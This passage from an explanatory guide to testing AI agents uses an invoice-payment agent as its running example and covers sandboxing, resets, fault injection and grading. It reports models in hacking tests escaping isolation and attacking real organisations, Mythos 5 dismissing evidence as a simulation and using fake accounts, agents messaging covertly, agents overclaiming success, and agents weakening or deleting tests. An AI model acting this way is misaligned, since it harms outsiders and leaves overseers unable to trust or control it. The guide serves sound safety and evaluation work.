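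By September, Anthropic had withdrawn that conclusion. It now described two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm. It also acknowledged that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

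The new interpretation rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results from the run without the preceding context were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

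The other models responded differently. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead far less often. The internal model's decision to stop looked encouraging in July, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the original result may have been luck.

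The September reading is better supported, because it draws on tests of the models' explanations instead of accepting them. But it doesn't excuse the test design. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The open connection made the attacks possible, and the models' faults help explain why the models didn't stop.

The Opus 4.7 result suggests that a scope that clearly stated what was off limits would have helped. The Mythos 5 experiment shows that a developer can't count on an agent to notice when a test has become real. It doesn't show that Mythos 5 would have ignored an explicit ban, because the experiment changed the evidence that the systems were real, not the model's permission to attack them.

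Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its models, so an outside check matters. It agreed to give METR access to staff and to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published the results of its incident investigation by early December 2026. METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate and based solely on Anthropic's August risk report.

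### Different routes to the same problem

OpenAI deliberately isolated its agents during hacking tests in July, but they found previously unknown flaws in the internal software service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to their test tasks. Agents that should have worked separately had also been leaving each other messages inside the service. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

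AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models under permissive conditions to learn what they could do, including in the hands of an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve harmful code. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), says that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm.

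| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Blocked, but the agents got round the block | Given deliberately |
| Main gap | No stated scope and no check of the network | A permitted service with its own internet connection | No explicit list of prohibited actions online |
| Discovery | Three to seven months after the earliest incidents | Early signs in late May, full investigation from July 19 | Three days after the activity began |

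AISI found the problem fastest even though its agents had the most freedom. It noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems on July 28 and, according to Cyber Daily, began investigating within an hour. An organisation has more reason to monitor traffic when it knows its agents are online than when it believes they have no internet access.

OpenAI had suitable monitors but did not run them on these tests. It later calculated that its current system for reading the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An internal team had also noticed some forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant these warning signs were. This is a good reason for a scope to name a person who will respond to warnings and can act on them.

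### What the organisations changed

Out-Law reports that AISI immediately ended its tests and quarantined the environments. Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models and moved the riskiest ones to stronger isolation. It resumed the tests with a live monitor that looks for attempts to leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If the monitor detects either, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

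Anthropic also tested its monitors on the original incidents. The new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 case because, like the model, it accepted the argument that the model was in a simulation. For the invoice agent, the most important alarms should therefore depend on facts that the agent's reasoning can't change, such as a connection to an unlisted address or a second payment for the same invoice.

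OpenAI quarantined the model that had driven the attack and rebuilt its test environments so that breaking one barrier would not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

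OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company's safeguards change as a model moves from research to staff use to public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises the details. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet depend on a model's alignment to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models offline, behind three layers of isolation. Once staff use a model for real work, the model has access to the internet, internal messages and source code, so alignment tests and checks on individual actions become more important.

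OpenAI also built a central system called Control Room, which can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts where the model generates output, so it doesn't depend on researchers adding a stop function to their own programs. If Control Room fails, research jobs using the most advanced models stop.

A fast switch is only part of the solution, as an incident on September 20 shows. A training agent used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said that people responding to its most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they could rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If that rule covered this alert, the responders missed the deadline by about two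 hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Its monitor now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

The invoice agent's developer should likewise stop the run first and decide afterwards whether the alarm was justified. Even 35 seconds can be too long. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an agent deleted a database and its backups in nine seconds. Stopping a run limits how far a failure spreads, but only withholding the necessary permissions can prevent a single quick, irreversible action.

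### When a staging copy is the better choice

The argument for live access is that some failures appear nowhere else. Anthropic admits that it saw no sign of misconduct this severe in its pre-release testing. It discovered the problem because a mistake had given its models access to the real internet, and only afterwards built simulations to study it. AISI also needs realistic conditions to show the government what an attacker could do.

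But outsiders bore the risk to produce that knowledge. They had not agreed to take part, could not prepare, and in some cases did not know anything had happened. Even a low failure rate can still lead to incidents when a laboratory runs a test more than a hundred thousand times. The tester also can't promise to repair the damage, because it may not know who was affected and can't make stolen data secret again. Deliberate internet access therefore needs a stronger justification than realism alone. Anthropic now runs hacking tests without internet access by default. Before allowing an exception for an unreleased model, it works with the tester to establish whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

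These incidents are weak evidence of how often an office agent would harm an outsider, because the models were following instructions to hack, with safeguards reduced. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests could fall more than a hundredfold with the normal ChatGPT harness and instructions. The invoice agent is much more likely to email the wrong supplier than to attack one, but the supplier hasn't agreed to receive mistaken emails either.

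A staging copy is better for testing the agent's own decisions, such as whether it notices a duplicate invoice. It is also better for new or heavily changed agents, tests with deliberate faults or hostile instructions, tasks that may be impossible, and any run that nobody can stop quickly. If a mistake would be permanent and affect someone who hasn't agreed to the test, the developer should use a copy even if it is less realistic.

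Using the live bank is justified for a narrow question that a copy can't answer, such as whether the bank accepts the company's payment references. The developer can ask the bank whether it offers a test account, or at least whether it permits the test. To see payments go through, she could ask two suppliers to accept a few €1 invoices, and set the bank permissions so that the agent can't pay anyone else. She should stay up and watch the first of these overnight runs.

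## Preparing the machine: resources, resets and injected faults

The machine an agent runs on can affect whether a run passes. If the invoice agent opens a large scanned attachment on a machine with too little memory, the operating system may kill the program before the agent has read the bill. The same run would pass on a machine with more memory. Processor time, network access, time limits and the load on outside services can also change the result. The developer has to choose these conditions and restore them before every run. She should then disrupt some of them on purpose to see how the agent copes.

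### How memory limits changed a benchmark score

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents complete by typing commands. Each attempt runs in a container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own files and limits. Anthropic noticed that its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

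The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced the limits. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate ceiling at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark recommends, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. The official leaderboard used a service that tolerates short spikes.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. Three of the settings show the pattern:

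| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within chance variation |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Success barely rose, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the agents must have been solving tasks they could not solve before.

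For example, one task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing many Python packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models code the mathematics themselves, which takes much less memory. Only methods that use little memory can therefore work under a tight limit, while heavier ones can also work under a generous limit.

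The threshold of three is approximate and specific to this benchmark. The extra memory may still have had an effect below it, even though the tests showed no clear difference there (p = 0.40). On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software projects, Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit, close enough together that any difference between scores at the two could be due to chance. It also recommends being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the configurations match.

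Unlike a benchmark designer, the invoice agent's developer needs to know how the agent performs on the company's own machine. Her test machine should have the same memory and processor limits, even if they are tight, because giving the agent more memory only in the test would hide a failure that will happen in use. If a run fails, she can repeat it with three times the memory to find out whether the memory limit caused the failure.

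### Time limits and busy services

Time limits can matter even more than memory. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had run out of time. Speed also explained much of the apparent difference in ability between harnesses. With a longer limit, a 20-point gap between harnesses running GPT-5.4 disappeared, and a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points.

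Speed also depends on how busy the model service and the computer are. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), the speed of the model service and the number of runs sharing one computer can each move Terminal-Bench scores by 5 to 10 points. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model service slows down under heavy use, but did not measure the effect. Running ten copies of the invoice test in parallel could cause timeouts that would never occur in the nightly run.

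The maintainers of Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's calibration method for version 4.0 in 2026. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processor capacity than necessary, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the maximum length.

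This is sensible for comparing what models can do, but an invoice agent that needs eight hours has failed if the bank sends payments at 06:00, before the agent finishes. The developer should keep her real deadline and record how long each run takes to see how close the agent comes to missing it.

The Terminal-Bench maintainers also number their versions to show what must be redone after a change. A change to the first number means that everyone must run the agents again, a change to the second means that old runs must be regraded, and a change to the third means that old results are still valid. New resource limits change the first number. A company could use the same rule so that nobody compares invoice test results from before and after it doubled the machine's memory.

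### When correct work fails

When an agent fails, it can be hard to tell whether the agent or the machine caused the failure. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing the machine without an agent. Sandman is Amazon's service for creating and cleaning up the containers in which coding agents train. The team took 500 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified that were known to be correct and ran the tests for each fix under 16 combinations of eight settings, including processor and memory limits, outgoing network traffic, the user account and the time zone.

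The verdict on 15 of the 500 fixes (3 per cent) depended on the test conditions. Eleven verdicts changed when the container blocked outgoing traffic, and four depended on processor limits. Such errors fall on the same tasks every time, so repeating the test under the same conditions won't reveal them. In a separate set of 2,401 tasks, the verdict depended on the conditions in 115.

Blocking the network is usually right for containment, but it can break a task. For example, the accounting program might download exchange rates from an address the developer forgot to allow, and the invoice agent would then fail on every bill in dollars.

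Sandman now checks for such problems by running a short program inside each container to compare the actual network access, limits, user and time zone with the intended ones. It also confirms that a known-correct solution passes and an empty one fails. Two tasks accepted an empty solution, so Yan and colleagues removed them. The invoice agent's developer could write a script that enters the thirteen correct payments and the one flag. The oracle should pass that script and fail a run in which nothing happens.

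### Restoring the machine between runs

A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine's state that a tester can return to. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that it has to cover both the files and the memory of running programs. If the tester restores only the files, a program may still hold file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk, while restoring only the memory will leave the program working with files that have changed since the snapshot.

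Their system saves both in about 11 milliseconds and restores them in about 2. This speed matters when an agent tries thousands of alternatives during training. For an overnight test, the developer can instead shut the machine down, copy its disk, and start every run from that copy. This is simpler because there are no running programs to restore.

A reset has to cover more than the agent's output files. Yan and colleagues reused containers after resetting only the project's files with the version-control program Git. They planted leftovers before 60 of 787 gradings, and the verdict was wrong in all 60 and in 4 others. There were no wrong verdicts with a more thorough method, which also checked installed packages, settings and running processes against a recorded starting state. The invoice agent could leave behind saved attachments, login cookies and notes about suppliers, any of which might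 make the second run easier than the first.

Restoring a machine from a snapshot also restores its old dates. An invoice that was due in a week when the developer made the snapshot will be overdue a month later, and the agent may treat it differently. She should generate new due dates for each run.

### Services that cannot be reset

Restoring the agent's machine does not reverse a payment the agent has already made. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank that recognises a repeated transfer by its reference number. The agent made a transfer and was then restored to a point just before it, so it had no record of the payment. In all ten trials, it sent the money again under a new reference number, and the bank accepted the transfer. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. A badly timed restart can leave the same gap in the agent's record,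 and *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes the problem more generally. The developer can reduce the risk by having the payment function build the reference from the supplier and invoice numbers instead of having the model invent one.

For a live service that nobody can reset, she has four imperfect options:

- She can open a fresh account for each run, which removes the history of earlier tests. However, a service may give new accounts lower limits or extra security checks.
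- She can reverse each action with a compensating one, such as cancelling a scheduled payment. The cancelled payment will probably stay in the bank's records, where the agent may find it in the next run.
- She can record the date and the version of every service and program. If results change, she can then see what else changed. According to Buchanan and colleagues, changes to outside software, services or web pages had affected about 12 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks.
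- She can repeat the test on different days and at different hours, alternating between the old and new versions of the agent. A slow day at the bank will then affect both versions.

### Replaying a recorded run

Recorded replies can replace a live service, but the agent may send requests that weren't recorded. In one test in *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three attempts on 84% of cases but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%, so mismatches could be common. A replay therefore needs a rule for unrecorded requests, such as stopping the run or sending them to a sandbox.

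Replaying every step also can't show whether a developer has fixed a tool, because the test returns the tool's recorded result instead of running it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives the example of an agent that trades shares. A user wanted to sell about $1,000 worth, but the agent ordered the sale of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Chawla and Koul's method replays the model's faulty request but runs the new version of the trading tool, which should now reject it.

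The method gave the expected results on all six recorded incidents. The evaluation also included 192 small changes to the repaired tools. Partial replay caught every change that let the unsafe action through again, while full replay caught none. The incidents were only three steps long and used scripted substitutes for the models, so the results show that the idea works but not how many faults it would catch in a real agent. For the invoice agent, the developer could replay a recorded request to pay the same bill twice and run the repaired payment function against a test bank.

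### How to inject a fault

Fault injection means deliberately causing an error, delay or bad reply to see how the agent responds. A basic procedure has six steps:

1. Restore the machine, run the task several times without a fault, and save each end state.
2. Choose one fault, the step at which it occurs, and how long it lasts.
3. Restore the machine again and repeat the run with the fault. Check the log to confirm that the fault occurred.
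4. Compare the end state with the fault-free runs, and look for anything that must never happen, such as a duplicate payment.
5. Remove the fault and let the agent continue. Check that it completes the unfinished work without repeating the rest.
6. Repair the agent or harness, then repeat the same fault. Keep the test for later versions.

A single fault-free run is a poor baseline. Kraishan (*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, 2026) ran six models on 24 tasks and found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A tester with one baseline run could easily blame the injected fault for a difference that would have appeared without it.

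The log matters because the agent may never reach the fault. When Kraishan removed a tool or renamed one of its parameters, the fault took effect in fewer than three-quarters of the runs, because the agent did not call that tool in the others. Counting those other runs as successes would make the agent look more robust than it is.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) added a control in which the fault-injecting software is switched on but changes nothing, which shows whether the software itself slows or disturbs the agent. To choose realistic faults, they classified problem reports from 1,774 open-source projects that provide tools for agents. About 70% of the failures were explicit error messages. When they injected a similar mixture into agents built on two open models, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.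 People are more likely to report a lasting fault than a brief one, so this mixture is probably harsher than what an agent would meet in an ordinary overnight run.

Some useful tests involve no technical failure. AWS's *Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* also recommends testing delayed approvals, changed input formats and rejections by other systems, all of which the invoice agent might encounter in its first month.

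### Faults that return bad data

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool that automates much of this procedure. It first runs an agent with its real tools and saves every reply from them. It then repeats the task with the saved replies, changing one to inject a fault. Any call that isn't in the recording goes to the real tool. A third run can repeat the fault with a proposed repair in place.

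They used it to test 12 faults, with ten scenarios for each, on five agents built from four models. The best agent, which used DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 105 of the 120 scenarios, and the weakest, which used Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77. The type of fault made a large difference:

| Type of fault | Examples | Runs passed by the five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | Timeout, server error, denied permission, renamed field | 184 of 200 |
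| Bad data without an error | Old value, contradiction, answer to another question, empty result | 95 of 200 |
| Hostile content | Hidden instruction, false claim, request to send data elsewhere | 184 of 200 |

Every agent did worst on bad data. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three of the five agents presented it as current, although the tool's reply included the year.

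Two other studies also found that agents handle explicit errors better than faults that return plausible data. In Kraishan's tests, agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults into real files and databases. Agents gave a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs with incomplete data, compared with 15.3% when the system denied them access. One agent reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half of the rows.

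Newer models may do better, but a model's general ability doesn't reliably predict this weakness. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered from faults almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but gave confident wrong answers more than three times as often.

Mazumder and Lia also tried several repairs on the Llama agent. Automatic retries raised its score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, but did not help with out-of-date values. Retries also seemed to fix denied permissions, but they would rarely do so in practice. AgentCheck changes only one reply, so the second attempt gets the normal reply, whereas a real system would refuse an account without permission again. Developers should therefore also test faults that persist across retries.

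AgentCheck also injects only one fault at a time, although real outages often cause several. Its creators wrote all the bad-data scenarios themselves, and they describe their findings as a hypothesis. The first run makes real tool calls, so any tool that can do damage needs a sandbox. Small score differences mean little, since the unrepaired Llama agent passed 8 of the 10 server-error scenarios in the main comparison but only 5 in the repair experiment.

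### One fault in the invoice agent

Suppose the developer wants to know what happens when the accounting database returns an incomplete list. She adds a fifteenth message to the usual fourteen invoices. It is a reminder from Weber & Sohn for a bill the company paid last week. In five runs without a fault, the agent finds the earlier payment and flags the reminder. Each run ends with thirteen payments and two flags.

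She then restores the machine and places a small program between the agent and the database. When the agent asks for past payments to Weber & Sohn, the program returns only 10 of the 20 records, leaving out last week's payment. The reply has no error message but still gives the total as 20. A careful agent would ask for the missing records or flag the reminder for the staff. The agent has failed if the end state contains a fourteenth payment, even if its summary sounds sensible.

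The total affects how to interpret a failure. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *SSCBench* that a test shows an agent ignoring evidence only if the evidence was visible before the agent acted. They examined 44 runs in which an agent relied on false information and contradicting evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of those runs. The developer should therefore repeat the invoice test without the total. If the agent pays twice only in that version, it had no sign that anything was missing, and the database's reply needs fixing more than the agent does.

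Next, she removes the fault and runs the agent for a second night without resetting the machine. The database now returns all 20 records, but on the first night the agent may have saved a note that the bill was unpaid. If it relies on that note, it could still pay the bill.

Telling the agent to check every result may not be enough, since Kraishan added such an instruction and saw no change in how often agents noticed problems. A stronger fix is to make the payment function search the full records itself and reject a second payment for the same invoice number. The developer can then inject the same fault again and confirm that the overnight run ends with thirteen payments.

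## Deciding whether a run succeeded

An oracle that checks for exactly thirteen correct payments will catch a duplicate, but it will also pass a run in which the agent made the payments with a colleague's password. To judge a whole run, the developer needs the end state, the log of actions, the side effects outside the task, and the agent's own report.

### Four kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence can look correct on a night when another reveals a failure:

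- The accounting database holds the right thirteen payments and one flag. The log shows that the agent couldn't open an old order with its own account, found a colleague's password in an email and logged in as her.
- The log contains only permitted actions, and the bank accepted all thirteen payments. An hour later the bank rejects the one to Weber & Sohn because of the ampersand, so the end state in the morning has twelve.
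- The agent's summary describes every payment accurately. However, the agent has also saved the attachments in a folder that the whole company can read.
- Nothing outside the task has changed, and the payments are right. But the summary says that the agent paid all fourteen invoices, so the staff never look at the one it flagged.

To check for side effects, the developer can list the changes the agent is allowed to make and investigate any others. MultiVerse (Yang et al.) uses a model to compare the agent's database changes with those of a reference solution, allowing for valid alternatives. On a real machine, the developer also has to compare files, sent mail and scheduled jobs.

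Developers often don't read the log of an overnight run if the result looks right. Huo and colleagues observe that developers read logs while debugging but rarely turn what they look for into automated tests. A script could easily check every run's log for logins to out-of-scope accounts.

### A grader with seven failure modes

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, built a grader that combines these kinds of evidence. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps that includes Gmail, Amazon and the payment service Venmo. They chose 206 scenarios in which the agent has to change something, with three versions of each, and added up to four hazards:

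- One of the user's contacts asks the agent to change the task.
- A record contains an instruction to do something unrelated.
- Someone asks for an action in an app that the task doesn't need.
- A payment or other change returns an error that doesn't reveal whether it went through.

Each task ran without hazards, with each hazard alone, and with all of them together. AppWorld's evaluator checked the end state to determine whether the agent had completed the task. Lia and Dipta's program then checked the databases, the log of calls and the agent's messages for seven kinds of failure. The percentages below are averages over 16 models.

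| Failure mode | Main evidence | Example for the invoice agent | No hazards | All hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible effect outside the task | End state, log | It emails one supplier's prices to another | 1.5% | 20.0% |
| Obeying someone other than the user | End state | It pays into a new account at a supplier's request | 0% | 36.5% |
| Obeying planted text | Log | It forwards bills to an address hidden in an attachment | 0% | 10.1% |
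| Writing to an app outside the task | Log | It edits a colleague's calendar because he asked | 0.5% | 17.9% |
| Mishandling an unclear error | Log | It resends a payment without checking the first | 0% | 48.9% |
| Overclaiming | Messages, end state, log | It reports fourteen invoices done after handling ten | 27.4% | 61.4% |
| Abandonment | Trajectory | It stops without sending a summary | 0.2% | 0.5% |

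The average pass rate fell from 69.5% without hazards to 31.3% with all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%, and GPT-6 Astra from 90.8% to 72.5%. Requests from the user's contacts caused the most failures and made the models fail 42.2% of the tasks they otherwise passed. The figure was 21.8% for unclear errors, 19.3% for requests involving other apps, and only 9.7% for planted text. A team that tests only for planted text would therefore miss the three hazards that caused more failures.

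Overclaiming means reporting success on an unfinished task or claiming an action that never took place. Abandonment means ending the run without reporting to the user. Overclaiming is more dangerous in an unattended run because it leads staff to think all is well, whereas a missing report can trigger an alarm. Overclaiming rose with hazards mostly because more runs failed. The share of failed runs in which the agent claimed success rose only from 81% without hazards to 88% with them. A report of success was therefore weak evidence that the agent had finished, even without hazards.

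Two runs show why the log matters for payments. Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers, and the first payment went through but returned an error. In one run, the agent checked its payments, found the $200 and moved on. In the other, it sent the money again. AppWorld's evaluator passed both runs because it checked who received money and the size of each payment, but not the number of payments. Across all the models, about a fifth of the runs in which an action took effect twice still passed, counting only runs where this hazard was the only one.

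Lia and Dipta tested their grader on 21 runs with known failures, and it classified all of them correctly. Two model judges also reviewed 200 runs and agreed with at least 95% of the grader's verdicts. The judges did not check its verdicts on overclaiming, which depend on AppWorld's evaluator. If that evaluator misses a duplicate payment, the grader may accept the agent's report of success.

Some of the rates are also easy to misread. When a change has already gone through, the grader flags any retry the agent makes without checking first, even if the app refuses the second request. Only 41.3% of the runs flagged for mishandling an error had a duplicate effect. In most scenarios, Lia and Dipta also told the agent to read the user's messages, which made it more likely to encounter the hazards.

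### When to check the steps

For some tasks, the end state is enough to judge whether a run succeeded. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) grades office work across several applications only by whether the right data ended up in the right systems. The agent can choose its own route, such as reading an attachment before or after it looks up the order.

For payments, the test needs to check the agent's steps as well as the end state. If the agent pays a €12,000 invoice at 01:10 and a manager approves it at 08:00, the end state looks the same as if she had approved it first. The developer should make the test require a step if the company would object to the agent skipping it, even when the result was right.

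Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *BizAgentBench*, apply this principle to 50 tasks based on the procedures of a large payments company. A run succeeds only if it meets three conditions:

Success = *G* ∧ *P* ∧ *F*

*G* means that the agent achieved the requested goals, *P* means that it followed the rules along the way, and *F* means that it left protected records alone and caused no prohibited side effects. The symbol ∧ means "and", so a run that achieves its goals but breaks a rule still fails.

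Suppose an account holds $60 and must always keep at least $20. The agent pays a $60 bill, and a later refund brings the balance back above $20. The final balance is high enough, but the agent broke the rule when it paid the bill. Four runs by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash similarly reached their goals after dipping below the required reserve. Qwen3.8-27B achieved its goals in 42.0% of runs but met all three conditions in only 32.7%, so more than a fifth of its apparent successes were invalid. Claude Opus 5 did best, meeting all three conditions in 64.0% of runs.

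Zhao and colleagues check whether the necessary conditions held at each important moment, rather than comparing the agent's actions with a fixed script. For an approval, that means checking that someone with the right authority approved that particular operation and its terms before it took place.

The invoice agent's oracle could do the same for every payment above €10,000. It would look for an approval from an authorized manager, made before the payment, with the same invoice number, amount and bank account. The approval and payment times should come from the company's systems and the bank, not from the agent's messages. The developer should then check that the oracle rejects an approval that arrives one minute after the payment or covers a different amount, and that it accepts a valid approval whether the agent requested it at the start of the night or just before paying.

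Breaking rules about procedure can account for many failures. In the MultiVerse tasks with extra instructions, 30.6% of failed attempts had the right outcome and an acceptable final message but broke an instruction. Yang and colleagues added those instructions specifically to make a model fail, so the share in ordinary work is probably lower.

### Faulty and weakened checks

The oracle itself can be wrong. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose creators had already put it through human review, checks by language models and attempts to cheat the tests. They still found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Some tasks had more than one kind:

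| Defect | Affected tasks | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests disagreed | 16 | The tests enforced a rule that the agent had never seen, or rejected a valid solution |
| The task changed after release | 12 | A software package, website or outside service was no longer the same |
| The environment was unsuitable | 8 | A correct solution or the test itself could run out of memory, disk space or time |

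In one task, the agent had to speed up a database query. The test also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, but the instructions included this requirement only after the task was repaired.

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores shifted by up to 12 percentage points, mostly upwards, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking, and the rank correlation was 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). Most of the change came from five tasks, each of which agents passed at most 15% of the time before the tests were repaired and more than half the time afterwards. Other repairs made tasks stricter, and the two weakest agents lost points.

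The stable ranking is reassuring for a company choosing between two models of clearly different ability. It is less useful to a company that will deploy its invoice agent only if it succeeds more than 95% of the time, because a faulty oracle could push the measured success rate above or below that threshold.

Running a known-correct solution catches some of these defects, but an oracle can accept that solution and still reject other correct ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that tests taken from software projects are often too strict because they were written to check one particular change. The invoice agent's developer should therefore test the oracle on several correct end states. For instance, the agent might flag the mismatched invoice with a different comment, or schedule a payment for any day before it is due.

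Agents can also damage the oracle if they have permission to edit it. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, studied a group of agents that wrote tests for a company's web application and repaired the ones that failed. One test required a value to be exactly 5. After several failed repairs, an agent changed it to accept almost any value except zero or an empty one, and the test passed. In another case, an agent deleted a test it could not fix, and the final report gave a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests.

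Across 300 reports, the system got every test to pass in 7 of 10 groups of scenarios. That figure overstates its success if some tests passed only because their checks had been weakened. Lee documents examples of this but doesn't measure how common it is. He recommends that a person approve any change to what a test checks or to the set of tests.

An agent under test doesn't need such access. The invoice agent's oracle should run on another machine, under an account the agent can't use. The oracle should also report how many checks it completed, and a run with fewer completed checks than expected should not count as a pass.

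### What programs, models and people miss

Programmed checks are fast and consistent, but they miss anything their author didn't think to test. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing whether a person or an agent had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or broke other code, and some didn't fix the original problem.

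The maintainers were inconsistent too. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. The estimate of one half already allows for this. Project standards may have changed since those patches were accepted, but the result still suggests that a single reviewer's rejection does not prove that the work is bad.

These figures cover models released up to late 2025, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, which human programmers normally have. The figures show that passing the tests is a lower standard than a maintainer's approval, but not that agents cannot meet the higher standard.

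Model judges can assess things that are hard to check with code, such as whether an email to a supplier is clear and polite. Their reliability depends on the question. In MultiVerse, human auditors agreed with 97.5% of the judges' verdicts on database changes and 92% of those on the agent's final message. On ClawBench, the judge and the human reviewer never both passed the same GPT-5.4 run. A judge that reads the agent's reasoning can also accept a bad argument, as Anthropic's monitor did when Mythos 5 reasoned that it was in a simulation.

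It helps to use two methods and investigate when they disagree. Yang and colleagues compared their programmed checks with the model judge and found that the programs had wrongly rejected an estimated 2.1% of attempts, which allowed them to correct the checks. For the invoice agent, a program should verify amounts, dates, accounts and approvals, and a model can assess the summary and any emails. An accountant should settle disagreements and review a random sample of the runs that both methods passed, since both may miss the same errors. The developer should also give her some runs already known to be good or bad, to estimate how often she is wrong.

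### Finding the cause of a failure

Once the developer knows that a run failed, she has to decide whether the model, the harness, the environment or the oracle was responsible. The following order saves work because it starts with the causes that are cheapest to rule out:

1. Save the end state, the logs and the agent's messages before resetting anything.
2. Check the oracle. Ask someone who hasn't seen its verdict to judge the saved evidence. If the run was in fact good, repair the oracle and grade the saved run again.
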